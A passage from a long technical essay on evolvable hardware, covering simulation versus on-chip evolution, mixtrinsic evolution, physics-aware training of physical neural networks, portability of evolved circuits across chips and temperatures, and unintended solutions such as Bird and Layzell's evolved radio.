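Sekanina and Vasicek applied this to standard benchmark circuits, some with over 100 inputs and 1,000 gates. After 12 hours of evolution per circuit, the evolved versions had on average 25 per cent fewer gates than those from conventional design tools. A circuit with 100 inputs has too many input combinations to test on a chip, so a proof of this kind needs a logical model of the circuit.

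Evolved digital circuits can also be easier to understand than Thompson's. Miller's group evolved a series of one-bit and two-bit adders in simulation. By inspecting them, the group recovered the principle of the ripple adder, in which each stage passes its carry to the next. Engineers already knew that principle, but nobody had given it to the program.

Some digital tasks have no complete specification. Sekanina's image filters, for example, compute each new pixel from a block of nine old ones, and their fitness is the average error on a training picture. His evolved filter for removing scattered black and white dots did better than the standard one on 25 test images and used about a quarter less of the FPGA. These tests are evidence that the filter works well, but they don't prove it, and running them in software doesn't make them more conclusive.

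### Why simulation prevailed

Simulation may have become dominant because people wanted designs they could reproduce and manufacture, but Whitley and colleagues put more weight on the loss of a suitable chip. The Xilinx XC6200 series, which included Thompson's chip, was unusual in having a publicly documented bitstream. They argue that experiments that evolved unclocked circuits directly on an FPGA had to stop when Xilinx discontinued the series. Later reviewers attributed the decline of this research to slow tests and poor scaling. Whitley and colleagues reply that nothing had shown it to be a dead end, and that researchers turned to more abstract methods because of a mistaken diagnosis.

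They are probably right about experiments like Thompson's, which nobody could repeat or extend on a newer FPGA without knowing its bitstream format. Other reconfigurable devices were harder to get.

The withdrawal of the Xilinx chip explains much less about the field as a whole, because other researchers chose simulation while the chip was still on the market, or for problems it could not have helped with. Koza's 64-processor machine was running SPICE in 1995, before Thompson published his tone discriminator, and the group in Tsukuba had used a logic simulator from the start. NASA used simulation to evolve an antenna, for which an FPGA would have been no use.

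The experiments by Whitley and colleagues also partly support the explanation that the team disputes. They knew the format of their Lattice chip, but the part they used has about 83,000 configuration bits (96 blocks of 864 each). They judged this too many to search, so they allowed only simple connections between neighbouring blocks. With this restriction, they evolved a circuit that produces large voltage swings and an oscillator whose frequency was off target by up to 100 Hz. They call the 3.5-second loading time by far their most limiting obstacle and say that Thompson's was similar. Koza's computing power had meanwhile grown by a factor of thousands.

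The loss of the chip probably ended one line of research early, but cheaper computing and the demand for reproducible designs would have favoured simulation anyway. Nobody seems to have asked the researchers of the time why they chose simulation, so how much each cause contributed is a matter of judgement.

### Automated design in 2026

Some recent systems use large language models where Koza relied on random variation. *ReLay* (Chu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies them to analogue layout, which Koza's group had left out. The software works out programs that would draw finished layouts, and collects into a library the constructions that recur across many of them. AI agents then use the library to write new layouts. The benchmark contains 1,050 layouts drawn by people, from single cells to full chips, for three manufacturing processes whose design rules are public. Agents with the library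 completed about as many tasks as agents that drew the shapes directly, with comparable electrical quality, and cost 64 to 77 per cent less per completed task.

For digital chips, *VPR-Evolve* (Wu, Jafri and colleagues, 2026) evolves the design software itself. VPR is an open-source program that decides where each part of a circuit goes on an FPGA and how to wire the parts together. One agent proposes a change to VPR's code, another implements it, and a third keeps it only if the score improves. The score combines the delay along the circuit's slowest path, the total wire length and VPR's running time. On five benchmark circuits with 37,000 to 167,000 elements, the best reductions were 9.8 per cent in delay, 18.1 per cent in wire length and 79.3 per cent in running time, though the combined score improved by at most 2.7 per cent.

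Every candidate is tested with a complete run of the software on the target circuit, and none is loaded onto a chip. VPR calculates the delay for a model FPGA, so the program that the agents are rewriting also produces the figures used to decide whether to keep a change. Wu and colleagues let the agents change only the parts of VPR that group, place and connect the circuit's elements.

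## The case for testing on both

A circuit evolved on a chip may depend on effects that no simulator models, in which case nobody can analyse it properly, while one evolved in a simulator may fail when built. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000), in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, proposed to guard against both problems by testing on the chip and in the simulator during evolution. A circuit would have to do well on both tests, so the search should end with designs that work in reality through effects the simulator models.

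The three worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where Stoica and colleagues had already found in the bell-curve experiments that only a fraction of the circuits that met the specification in simulation worked on the chip. The laboratory had designed the chip, so it could test circuits both in simulation and on the chip, which few others could do. People who evolved circuits on commercial chips often had no accurate model, because the manufacturers kept the details secret, and people who evolved analogue circuits in simulation often had no programmable chip to try them on.

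### Why a chip and a simulator disagree

Some mismatches come from the model of the hardware. The experimenter may have simplified it to save computing time, or may not know enough about how the factory made the chip. Temperature or radiation, for instance, can also change the chip after the model has been fitted to it. The switches on the laboratory's transistor array show how a small simplification can matter. An open switch has a resistance of millions or billions of ohms, which a designer would normally treat as no connection. Yet some of the evolved bell-curve circuits contained transistors whose gates were connected only through open switches. A model with perfect switches would leave those gates with no defined voltage.

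The simulator can also fail when the model is good. SPICE solves its equations by successive approximation, and sometimes the approximations do not converge. A person can often help by adjusting a few values, but cannot do this for every candidate in an evolutionary run. SPICE also requires the initial charges and voltages, which may be unknown for an unusual circuit.

Tests on hardware can also be wrong. Charge left behind by one circuit can affect the next. The measuring equipment draws some current, which changes the circuit being measured, and delays or errors in the signal generators and converters can distort the result. Stoica and colleagues saw circuits that did well in the rapid sequence of tests during evolution but poorly when tested alone. In such a case the chip's score is misleading, and a low score in the simulator would have been a useful warning.

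### How to combine the scores

In combined mixtrinsic evolution, every candidate gets both tests and receives a single score, such as the average. In complementary mixtrinsic evolution, each candidate gets only one test, chosen at random, with probability P of being tested on the chip. Its descendants will eventually get the other test.

The choice of formula can decide which circuit wins. Suppose three circuits have these scores:

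| Circuit | On hardware | In simulation | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 |

Averaging selects C, because its perfect score on the chip makes up for a weaker one in the simulator. Taking the lower score selects B. Which is better depends on what C's 0.7 means. If C's output voltage is a little low in the simulator, an engineer might well accept it. If C gives a wrong answer for one of the inputs, the simulator is a poor guide to how C works, which defeats the purpose of testing there.

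With random assignment and P = 0.5, circuit A scores 1.0 and beats B whenever it goes to the chip. A single copy of A has a 1 in 32 chance of going to the chip five times in a row. But a circuit that scores 1.0 usually leaves several copies, and if there are four, the chance that at least one goes to the chip next time is 15 in 16. A's descendants can therefore survive by luck for a while, especially in a small population.

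Over many tests the luck evens out, and a circuit's expected score is

P × (score on hardware) + (1 − P) × (score in simulation).

For P = 0.5 this is the plain average, so complementary evolution is a noisier version of combined evolution that needs half as many tests. Stoica and colleagues suggest raising P to save time where the chip is faster, but they do not discuss a drawback. Circuit A's expected score is 0.2 + 0.8P, which exceeds B's 0.8 once P is above 0.75. Selection then favours a circuit that barely works in the simulator over one that works fairly well in both.

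### The AND-gate experiments

The group tested these methods on an AND gate, whose output should be high only when both inputs are high. Each circuit had to fit into one eight-transistor cell of the array. Every run had 30 circuits and lasted 30 generations. The group did about 20 runs on the chip alone, about 20 in simulation alone, and five with each mixed method. The combined runs used a simple average, and the complementary runs used P = 0.5.

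The fitness function rewarded a higher voltage for logical 1. The circuit that scored highest on this measure in the SPICE simulator gave an unsatisfactory response on the chip, although a slightly less fit one from the same final generation worked. A circuit evolved on the chip failed in simulation. In the mixed runs, each of the six best circuits from the last generation behaved similarly on the chip and in the simulator.

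This is very little evidence. Stoica and colleagues do not report how many of the circuits from the roughly 40 unmixed runs would have passed both tests, so there is no failure rate to compare with the mixed runs. One of the two simulated circuits they discuss passed. The six best circuits in a population of 30 are probably close relatives, so six successes are not much more evidence than one. An AND gate is also an easy target. The group expected mixed evolution to produce circuits that also work on other chips, but these experiments did not test that.

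They admit that their evidence is "only empirical" and rely on the argument that selection should favour circuits that respond alike in both tests. The argument is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that evolution can find such circuits in a reasonable time. The experiments show that it can for one simple gate. In a footnote, they also acknowledge that they are strongly biased by experience with one chip and one model, and that the mismatch mainly concerns analogue circuits that do not use well-understood building blocks.

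### What mixing gives up

Any circuit that relies on physics outside the model will do badly in the simulator, so mixed evolution tends to discard it. Stoica and colleagues count this as an advantage because engineers can simulate the surviving circuits under conditions not used during evolution, and the designs are more likely to follow normal rules and less likely to depend on one manufacturing process.

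Testing on both would have removed Thompson's main reason for using a chip. His tone discriminator worked almost perfectly on the FPGA but never in SPICE, so the lower of its two scores would have been close to zero.

Mixing also gives up most of the chip's speed. Even if 90 of every 100 candidates for the group's analogue-to-digital converter were tested on the chip, those 90 tests would take about a millisecond, while the other ten, in SPICE, would take at least ten seconds. For circuits like this, the chip mainly serves as a check on the simulator. Evolving in simulation and trying only the finalists on the chip is an easier way to get that check. Mixed evolution is worth the extra trouble if the finalists would otherwise all fail.

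Stoica and colleagues also proposed the opposite procedure, divergent evolution, which rewards a circuit for working on the chip and failing in the simulator. This could help find physical effects that the simulator leaves out. They tried two formulas. One divided the hardware score by the simulation score, and the other added the inverse of the simulation score to the hardware score. Preliminary experiments produced circuits that worked only on the chip.

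Both formulas can be exploited. Circuit A in the table gets 1.0/0.2 = 5 from the division. A nearly useless circuit that scores 0.2 on the chip and 0.02 in the simulator gets 10, because the formula rewards failure in simulation more than success on hardware. The sum has the same fault, giving the two circuits 6 and 50.2. Requiring a minimum score on the chip would prevent this.

### Mixing models and tests

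A circuit can pass its tests both in simulation and on a chip and still have a fault that neither test covers. *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) describes several such cases. One evolved NAND gate worked when the inputs changed every few microseconds, but gave wrong outputs when they changed over seconds. It was one of several circuits the group had evolved that worked only if the inputs switched before some stored charge drained away. An OR gate had passed its test with the four input combinations in one fixed order, but when the group tried every possible change from one combination to another, some transitions were very slow.

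The group therefore extended mixtrinsic evolution to tests that don't need a chip. Experimenters can give the same circuit both a fast and a slow test, or simulate it with models of several manufacturing processes. To save time, they can run most of a population on a simple transistor model and the rest on the manufacturer's detailed one.

They also had an evolved circuit made as a custom chip, which they believed nobody had done before. The circuit is a logic gate that acts as a NOR at a supply of 1.8 volts and as a NAND at 3.3 volts. They evolved it entirely in simulation, using a simplified transistor model and a population of 40 circuits over 400 generations. The test included every input change that should alter the output and lasted long enough to catch circuits that relied on stored charge. They also let inputs connect only to the gates of transistors, so that the circuit could drive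 others like it. The finished chip behaved much as the simulation had predicted. The group's most practical success therefore came from careful testing in simulation alone.

### Physics-aware training

A more recent method, for training physical neural networks, uses a device and a model in a different way. A physical neural network is hardware, such as an optical chip, whose adjustable settings serve as the adjustable numbers in an ordinary neural network. Ordinary networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much the error would change if each number rose slightly. A physical device produces an output but doesn't perform this calculation. One could change each setting slightly in turn and measure the effect, but that takes at least one measurement per setting for every update.

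Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, got round this with physics-aware training. They run the input through the real device, measure the output y and compare it with the target to get the error L. They then use a digital model only to estimate how the output depends on the settings θ. The update is

θ ← θ − η × (∂L/∂y at the measured output) × (∂y/∂θ according to the model),

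where η is a small step size.

Suppose a device with one setting, θ, produces 2θ + 0.5, its model predicts 1.8θ, and the target is 3. Training in the model alone stops at θ = 1.67, where the model gives 3 but the device gives 3.83. Physics-aware training continues until the device's measured output is 3, at θ = 1.25. The model's slope is 1.8 instead of 2, but it has the right sign, so each small step moves θ in the right direction. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) state in *Training of Physical Neural Networks* that, in general, the model's gradient need only be roughly aligned with the true one.

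Wright and colleagues tested this by training a network to tell seven spoken vowels apart. The network consisted of five successive passes of laser pulses through a crystal that doubles the frequency of light. Training in the model alone gave at most about 40 per cent accuracy on the apparatus, although the model was good and included the noise. Physics-aware training reached 93 per cent there. An error in the simulated output of one layer feeds into the next and grows, whereas physics-aware training uses the measured output at each stage. On handwritten digits, a vibrating metal plate reached 87 per cent, a transistor circuit 93 per cent, and a combination of optics and ordinary digital layers 97 per cent. The digital layers in the combined system reached about 90 per cent alone.

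Unlike mixtrinsic evolution, physics-aware training scores solutions only on the device's output, so they can use physics that the model lacks, provided the model's gradients are good enough. However, the settings may suit only the device they were trained on.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, looked at both weaknesses. They simulated an optical network with large random manufacturing errors and trained it using gradients from an error-free model. Physics-aware training reached only 67.7 per cent on handwritten digits, slightly below the 69.1 per cent from training in the model alone. Xu and colleagues then changed the quantity to be minimised to

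L + α × ‖∂L/∂θ‖,

where the added term is large if small changes in the settings would change the error a lot, and α sets its weight. In practice they used a cheaper approximation to it. With this change, physics-aware training reached 96.1 per cent, and 95.2 per cent when they moved the settings to simulated devices with other errors. Training in the error-free model alone, with the same term added, reached 94.1 per cent. So in this test, most of the improvement came from making the solution less sensitive and only two points from having the device in the loop. The "device" was itself a simulation, however, and a real one could differ from its model in less convenient ways.

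*Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design* (Zhao, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares physics-aware training with training in a model alone, using a real optical chip. The chip has about 10,000 regions, and a projected pattern of light sets how fast light travels through each one. The task was to send four beams to four outputs in a given order. The worst leak into a wrong output was about 1 per cent of the intended power (−20 dB) with physics-aware training, and about 3 per cent (−15 dB) with training in the model alone. Both used a model slightly less accurate than the group's best. With the best model, physics-aware training reduced the leak to 0.2 per cent (−27 dB), so the quality of the model still mattered a good deal. Collecting the 500,000 measurements for that model took 43 hours, after which each new task took 10 to 20 minutes.

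Other groups divide the work between device and model differently. *Programmable on-chip nonlinear photonics* (2025) describes physics-aware training alongside a much simpler method that changes the settings at random, measures the device, and keeps the change if the error falls. This simpler method needs no model and is close to evolution with a population of one. In *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026), training starts in a digital copy of the device, where the network reaches 97.45 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits. Random changes to the device's settings then fine-tune the network.

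A model and hardware can also be made to agree without training on hardware. *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters* (Xi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built from a single operation that optical, electronic and acoustic devices can all perform. The group trained it once in software and used the same parameters on all three. On a test with four kinds of clothing and accessories, the accuracies were 97.6, 98.4 and 98.2 per cent. Like mixtrinsic evolution, this confines the solution to physics that the model contains, but the designers impose the limit in advance. They also have to operate each device within the range where the model holds. In the optical version, driving the light modulator harder gives a clearer signal but distorts it, and by the group's calculations too strong a drive in the first layer would cut accuracy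 from 98.4 to 55.4 per cent.

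## Whether evolved circuits work on other chips and in other conditions

Thompson's 1996 measurements of his tone circuit showed milder limitations than either of two later versions of the story, and he had not yet tried a second chip. Retellings often end with the circuit failing on every other chip. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, says that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one particular FPGA.

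### Moving, heating and cooling the tone discriminator

Thompson suspected that the circuit would fail elsewhere, since every chip has slightly different delays and capacitances. To test this, he loaded the 50 circuits of the final population, one at a time, into another 10 × 10 region of the same FPGA. The previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, a loss that leaves a circuit able to tell the two tones apart, though not cleanly. Another circuit came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new region.

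He then let evolution continue there, and after 100 generations performance was perfect again. At 50 five-second tests per generation, this takes about seven hours, compared with two to three weeks for the original run. When he moved the new population back to the old region, its best circuit also lost some of its score, but another circuit in the population again worked perfectly.

A population therefore moved more easily than any single circuit in it. Layzell later studied a related effect, in which a hardware fault stops the best circuit from working but another member of the population still works. According to Gordon and Bentley, he found that this happened because descendants of an earlier design, built on a different principle, had survived in the population. Keeping the rest of the population is therefore useful to an engineer who expects to move an evolved circuit.

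Thompson also varied the temperature. During evolution the case of the chip had stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that whole range. He then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. In the heat, the output for the 10 kHz tone, which should have stayed at 5 volts, dropped to 0 for a small fraction of the time. In the cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone, which should have stayed at 0, rose to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time.

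The circuit's timing relied on physical properties that change with temperature. The limits between "low" and "high" tones rise with heating and fall with cooling. At 31.2°C the output was steadily high for everything above 4.5 kHz, so at 43.0°C that limit must have moved past 10 kHz. An ordinary digital circuit usually shows no change until it nears its thermal limit, and then fails abruptly.

When Thompson and Layzell analysed the circuit a few years later, they loaded it onto a different FPGA of the same model and reported that it performed worse, but gave no figure. Gordon and Bentley say the design was not portable to another FPGA or to another area of the same one. That is a harsh description of the move within the chip, which caused a 7 per cent loss that further evolution soon repaired.

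Moving the circuit to another region of the same chip was an easy test, however, because both regions shared the same piece of silicon, package and power supply. Chips from different batches may differ much more.

### Newer chips and a liquid crystal

Whitley and colleagues got much worse results on the Lattice iCE40. Their evolved oscillator was modelled on one of Thompson's that was meant to run at about 1 kHz. They loaded the best one onto three other chips of the same model. It gave no measurable output on two of them, and a stronger signal at about 30 kHz on the third. Their hand-designed oscillator varied by only 6 per cent across four such chips, so the evolved circuit was far more sensitive to differences between chips.

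The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. As the original chip was heated to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to 0 volts. Once the chip had cooled, the circuit worked as before. When the chip was refrigerated at 7°C, the output appeared only after several minutes, as the chip approached its usual operating temperature.

Whitley and colleagues moved only one circuit, the best individual from a run of 100 generations, and its frequency varied even on the chip where it had evolved. Another member of the population might have worked on the new chips, as happened when Thompson moved his circuit, or a little more evolution might have repaired the oscillator. Their result shows that an evolved circuit can fail completely on another chip, but not how often this happens or how hard it is to fix.

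*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes how another team repeated the tone experiment on an iCE40. The team mapped the structure of the old Xilinx chip onto the new one and evolved a working tone discriminator. This shows that evolution can solve the problem again on a different make of chip, but not that a finished circuit can be moved from one chip to the other.

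The team's method also allows over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier ones. If the comparison is with the 3.5 seconds that Whitley and colleagues needed to load a circuit, loading one now takes about 27 milliseconds. At that speed, loading 250,000 circuits, as in Thompson's experiment, would take about two hours, compared with ten days at 3.5 seconds each. Faster loading makes it more practical to test every candidate in several conditions, since the circuit may have to be reloaded for each one.

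The open-source software *BitstreamEvolution*, also for the iCE40, can start a run from a saved population. Anyone with two of these cheap chips could therefore move a whole population from one to the other. Neither Thompson's relocation test nor the 2021 experiment included such a transfer.

A solution can even fail on the device where it evolved. *Evolution in Materio* reports an experiment that used a liquid-crystal device instead of a chip to tell a 100 Hz tone from a 5 kHz one. Not every attempt succeeded, but one produced a working discriminator. When the experimenters reloaded a configuration that had worked, it failed, but the behaviour returned after the population evolved for another two or three generations. Earlier tests may change the state of the crystal, and the next solution may depend on that change. Thompson had guarded against this on his FPGA by resetting the chip before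 every test.

### Scoring a circuit on several chips

In all these experiments, evolved circuits could rely on anything that stayed the same from one test to the next. Thompson tested every circuit in the same corner of the same chip, at about the same temperature. A circuit that depended on the exact delays in that corner scored just as well as one that would have worked anywhere, so selection did not favour the more general circuit. The same is true of a simulator with fixed settings. Gordon and Bentley point out that Koza's circuits evolved at a simulated 27°C, and that nothing favoured those that would also work at other temperatures.

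Evolution may make circuits somewhat robust without extra tests. Thompson argued that a genetic algorithm tends to settle on solutions whose close variants also score well, because a solution that almost any mutation ruins leaves few good offspring. The circuit should therefore tolerate many hardware faults that have the same effect as a mutation. In his robot controller, for example, a fault in one memory bit has the same effect as a mutation of that bit. A temperature change is different because it alters every delay on the chip at once, and no single mutation does that.

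The obvious remedy is to vary whatever the circuit should not depend on. Suppose that an experimenter has five chips and three candidate circuits:

| Circuit | Chip 1 | Chips 2, 3 and 4 | Chip 5 | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 each | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 each | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 each | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.6 |

Anyone who tests only on chip 1 will prefer A to B, although A is nearly useless on the other four chips. A ranks last by both average and worst score. As with the mixtrinsic scores, the best choice depends on the measure, since C has the highest average and B has the highest worst score. If a score of 0.6 means a faulty product, a manufacturer who chose C could expect to scrap about one unit in five, and would be better off with B.

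If five chips run in parallel, testing every candidate on all of them takes no longer than testing on one, but the experimenter needs five sets of measuring equipment. Testing every candidate on a single chip at five temperatures or supply voltages, one after another, would have lengthened Thompson's run from two or three weeks to between ten and fifteen weeks, not counting the time the chip takes to warm up or cool down.

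Testing each candidate on just one chip, picked at random, reduces the amount of testing, but a poor circuit can then survive by luck, as in complementary mixtrinsic evolution. For example, A will still beat B whenever both are tested on chip 1. Differences between chips kept Whitley and colleagues from dividing up a population, but the same differences would help someone who wants a portable circuit, as long as each circuit's descendants were tested on other chips in later generations.

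However, the worst score is more sensitive to noise than the average, because it depends on a single reading. If a circuit is equally good on all five chips, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of the five readings has a standard deviation of about 0.022 and the lowest has one of about 0.033. The lowest reading is also about 0.06 too low on average, so B's worst score would typically be 0.84 instead of 0.9.

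Selecting circuits by their worst score across chips causes a more serious problem early in the search. If a mutation raises a circuit's score from 0.2 to 0.4 on four chips and changes nothing on the fifth, the average rises from 0.2 to 0.36 but the worst score stays at 0.2. Selection would not favour this useful mutation. Thompson's first scoring method for the tone discriminator also failed to reward useful mutations. One way to avoid this is to evolve a working circuit on one chip and add the other chips afterwards.

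A circuit's worst score, even if high, describes only the chips it was tested on. A circuit that fails on half of all chips has a 1 in 32 chance of working on five chips picked at random, so in a run with hundreds of thousands of tests, many such circuits could pass by luck. A fair final test therefore needs chips that were not used during evolution.

### Thompson's experiments with varied conditions

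Thompson had proposed such a remedy at the end of his 1996 paper. He planned to take about ten FPGAs from separate batches, so that they would differ as much as possible, and keep them at different temperatures with electric heat pumps. He would also vary the supply voltage and score each circuit on how well it worked under all the conditions. He thought success was uncertain, because no experiment could cover every combination of conditions, but he saw good reason to think evolution could be made to find general solutions more easily than specialised ones.

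In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, Thompson (1998) carried out a version of the plan using apparatus he called the Evolvatron. As Gordon and Bentley describe it, he drew up an "operational envelope" of seven factors that affected the tone discriminator: temperature, power supply, manufacturing variations, packaging, electronic surroundings, output load and the circuit's position on the FPGA. He then evolved the final population of the tone experiment further on five different FPGAs kept at the limits of the envelope.

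Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five. Gordon and Bentley do not explain whether a case is a chip or a run, or how robust the circuits became, so the figure is hard to interpret, but it does show that the procedure can help and can also fail. The five chips covered only a small part of the envelope, since even with just two extremes for each of the seven factors there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

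Gordon and Bentley contrast this partial success with attempts to evolve a three-bit multiplier from part of its truth table, none of which produced a fully correct circuit. The results probably differ because of how the test cases are related. Delays and capacitances usually change gradually with temperature, so a circuit that works at two temperatures has a fair chance of working between them. The rows of a truth table aren't related in this way, so a multiplier can give the right answer for 5 × 6 and the wrong one for 5 × 7.

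In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) then ran a similar experiment with an added 6 MHz clock signal, which the evolving circuits could use or ignore. They again tested the circuits across the operational envelope. The evolved circuit used the clock, and it behaved exactly the same in the digital simulator of PSpice, a version of SPICE, as it did on the chip. The original tone discriminator had never worked in simulation.

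Using the clock makes sense because the circuit's own delays vary between chips and with temperature, while an external clock signal can be the same everywhere. At 6 MHz, the high half of a 1 kHz wave lasts 3,000 clock ticks and that of a 10 kHz wave lasts 300, so a circuit that depends on the clock can tell the tones apart even if its gates are somewhat faster or slower than expected.

The circuit behaved digitally, although nothing in the experiment had forced it to. The original experiment had neither a clock nor varied conditions, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Some robustness had evolved in 1998 without a clock, which suggests that a clock is helpful but not essential.

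The robust circuit seems to have lost much of what Thompson had hoped to gain from the physics of the chip. He still did not think it was conventional. The simulation showed many transient signals, and he suggested that evolution can find circuits that work within the digital abstraction but that a human designer would not consider. Such circuits would be portable for the same reason that ordinary digital designs are.

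Varying the conditions and mixtrinsic evolution both penalise a circuit for relying on the quirks of one chip. Varying the conditions needs no simulator and lets the circuit use physical effects that no simulator includes, as long as all the test chips share them. But a circuit that uses these effects may be hard to analyse.

### Fitting the circuit to the chip or the temperature

A designer can also accept that an evolved circuit suits only one device, and evolve or adjust the circuit separately for each device. Gordon and Bentley give the example of analogue filters for mobile telephones. The components in these filters never have exactly the values the designer specified, but a genetic algorithm can adjust each finished filter until it behaves as intended. The maker can then use cheaper components and throw away fewer chips. Whitley and colleagues cite a similar method that corrects the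 timing of clock signals inside a finished chip. These methods start from a design that already roughly works, so they should take far less time than evolving a circuit from scratch.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied the same idea to temperature. Tech Briefs reports that researchers there took an AND gate that had evolved at 27°C and heated it to 180°C. Its output went wrong, and they then evolved a new gate that worked at the higher temperature. The heat had changed the chip's components, but they could still form a working gate if the program connected them differently. The laboratory was interested in space missions, where electronics may have to work below −220°C or above 470°C. Engineers usually make the individual components more resistant, as Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) explain in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*.

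*EHW Approach to Temperature Compensation of Electronics* proposes covering a very wide temperature range by evolving several circuits, each of which meets the specification over part of the range. If the circuits are evolved before the mission, the spacecraft needs only a thermometer and enough memory to store them.

If evolution must happen during the mission, the computer that runs the genetic algorithm must also survive the conditions. In later experiments at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, −196.6°C, evolution restored circuits that had stopped working, and the experimenters ran preliminary tests of whether the processor running the search would survive extreme cold. Evolution during a mission also requires a way to test the circuits on board, and most of the candidates will be bad. Gordon and Bentley report that Stoica and colleagues at the laboratory concentrated on sensors because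 they thought nobody could yet validate circuits evolved in this way well enough to let them control a spacecraft.

A polymorphic gate is meant to behave differently under different conditions. The laboratory evolved one that works as an AND gate at 27°C and an OR gate at 125°C. The two functions differ only when one input is 0 and the other is 1, in which case the output should be 0 at 27°C and 1 at 125°C. The fitness function therefore has to include tests at both temperatures, with a different truth table for each. A gate of this kind could change what a circuit does when it overheats, without a separate sensor and switch.

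The gate that the laboratory had made as a custom chip is also polymorphic, but its function changes with the supply voltage instead of the temperature. Its success also showed that a design could move from simulation to silicon. Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues had built their first transistor array partly to test such transfers, but the custom chip went further because its transistors had fixed connections instead of the array's switches.

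## Unintended solutions on hardware and in simulators

Thompson's tone discriminator was fragile, but it did tell the two tones apart. A search can also find a circuit that earns a high score without doing the task. In the best-known example from evolvable hardware, a circuit that was supposed to generate its own signal instead picked one up from nearby computers. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how this happened.

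### An oscillator without capacitors

An oscillator produces a steady, repeating signal. Engineers usually set its frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Lower frequencies need larger capacitors, which are hard to build into a chip, so manufacturers generally add them externally, at some expense. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator that ran at exactly 25 kHz without capacitors.

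He used the evolvable motherboard, a test platform he had built at Sussex. It is a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches, with sockets for small boards that carry whatever components the experimenter chooses. Here they carried ten transistors. The genotype determined which switches were closed, and loading a new circuit took less than a millisecond. A closed switch behaves like a small resistor with a little capacitance and inductance, so the switches could become working parts of a circuit.

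A loop of logic gates will oscillate almost of its own accord. Transistors do so only if the voltages around them are within narrow ranges, and a random circuit hardly ever meets these conditions. Layzell confirmed this in preliminary runs that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. He therefore decided to reward any output, even noise. An oscillator is essentially an amplifier that feeds its own input, so a circuit that merely amplifies noise is already part of the way there. The score was

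fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz;
fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below.

Here a is the amplitude of the output and f its frequency, both averaged over 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are f_min and f_max, so f_min/f_max is higher for a steadier signal. The constant k is the conversion factor of the device that turned frequency into voltage. Layzell set it to 0.12 volts per kilohertz, so that 25 kHz gave 3 volts. A steady signal at 25 kHz therefore scores 3 on the second term, and one at 10 kHz scores 1.2. A signal that averages 25 kHz but varies between 20 and 30 kHz scores 3 × 20/30 = 2.

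Layzell set the 60 Hz limit so that one stray signal in the laboratory, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, would not count as oscillation.

Ten of the 20 runs produced circuits that oscillated within 1 per cent of 25 kHz, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call these the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequency, but they could not work out how the circuits produced that frequency. Unlike Thompson's simulated oscillator, the one they probed did not use beating. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit did not oscillate.

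### The evolved radio

Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from the PCs in the laboratory. The waves happened to be stable enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. Bird and Layzell do not say how many of the ten unsuccessful runs ended this way.

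A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the motherboard acted as the aerial, and they reached the transistors through an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate responded to people nearby for the same reason. Their output voltage rose and stayed high when someone brought a hand close, and it fell again if the person was touching earth.

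The reward for amplitude helped both the oscillators and the radios. Without it, evolution would have had almost nothing to select in the early generations. It also let circuits that only amplified survive long enough for an aerial to supply a signal. The rest of the formula measured the signal's frequency but not its source. A longer sample would probably have exposed the fluctuation, and so would a minimum of 100 millivolts. That minimum would have had to be introduced late in the run, because at the start it would have removed the reward for weak noise.

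### Instruments, mains and leftover charge

Layzell had already seen a circuit use laboratory equipment. In experiments he reported in 1998, he tried to evolve a NOT gate, whose output should be high when its input is low and low when its input is high. The motherboard carried two transistors on a 2.8-volt supply. A converter card in a computer measured the output for 100 inputs in random order, half high and half low. The score was the total output in millivolts for the low inputs minus the total for the high ones, so a perfect gate would score 50 × 2,800 = 140,000.

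For about 2,000 generations evolution made no real progress, and then within 50 more it found a gate that scored around 133,000. According to its circuit diagram, the gate should not have worked, because it did not use the 0-volt line and the current had no way out. The current was leaving through Layzell's oscilloscope, which has an input resistance of ten million ohms. He was using it to watch the output, and the scoring didn't require it. When he unplugged it, the gate stopped working. The gate scored almost the same with other transistors in the sockets, so a test on new components would not have revealed that it depended on the oscilloscope.

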